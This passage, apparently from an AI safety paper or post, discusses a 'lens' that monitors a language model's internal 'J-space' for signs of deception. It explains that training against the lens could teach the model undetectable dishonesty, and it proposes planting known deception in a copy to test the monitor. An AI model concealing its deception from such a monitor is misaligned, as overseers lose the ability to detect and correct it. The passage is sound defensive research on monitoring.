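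As with GRACE's guard, developers could also weaken the lens by training against it. If they penalised a model whenever "fraud" appeared in its J-space, it might learn forms of dishonesty that the lens could not detect. Reflection training poses a milder version of this risk because it fills the J-space with words like "honest". Before relying on the lens to monitor a model trained this way, developers could plant a known form of deception in a copy and check whether the lens still detects it.
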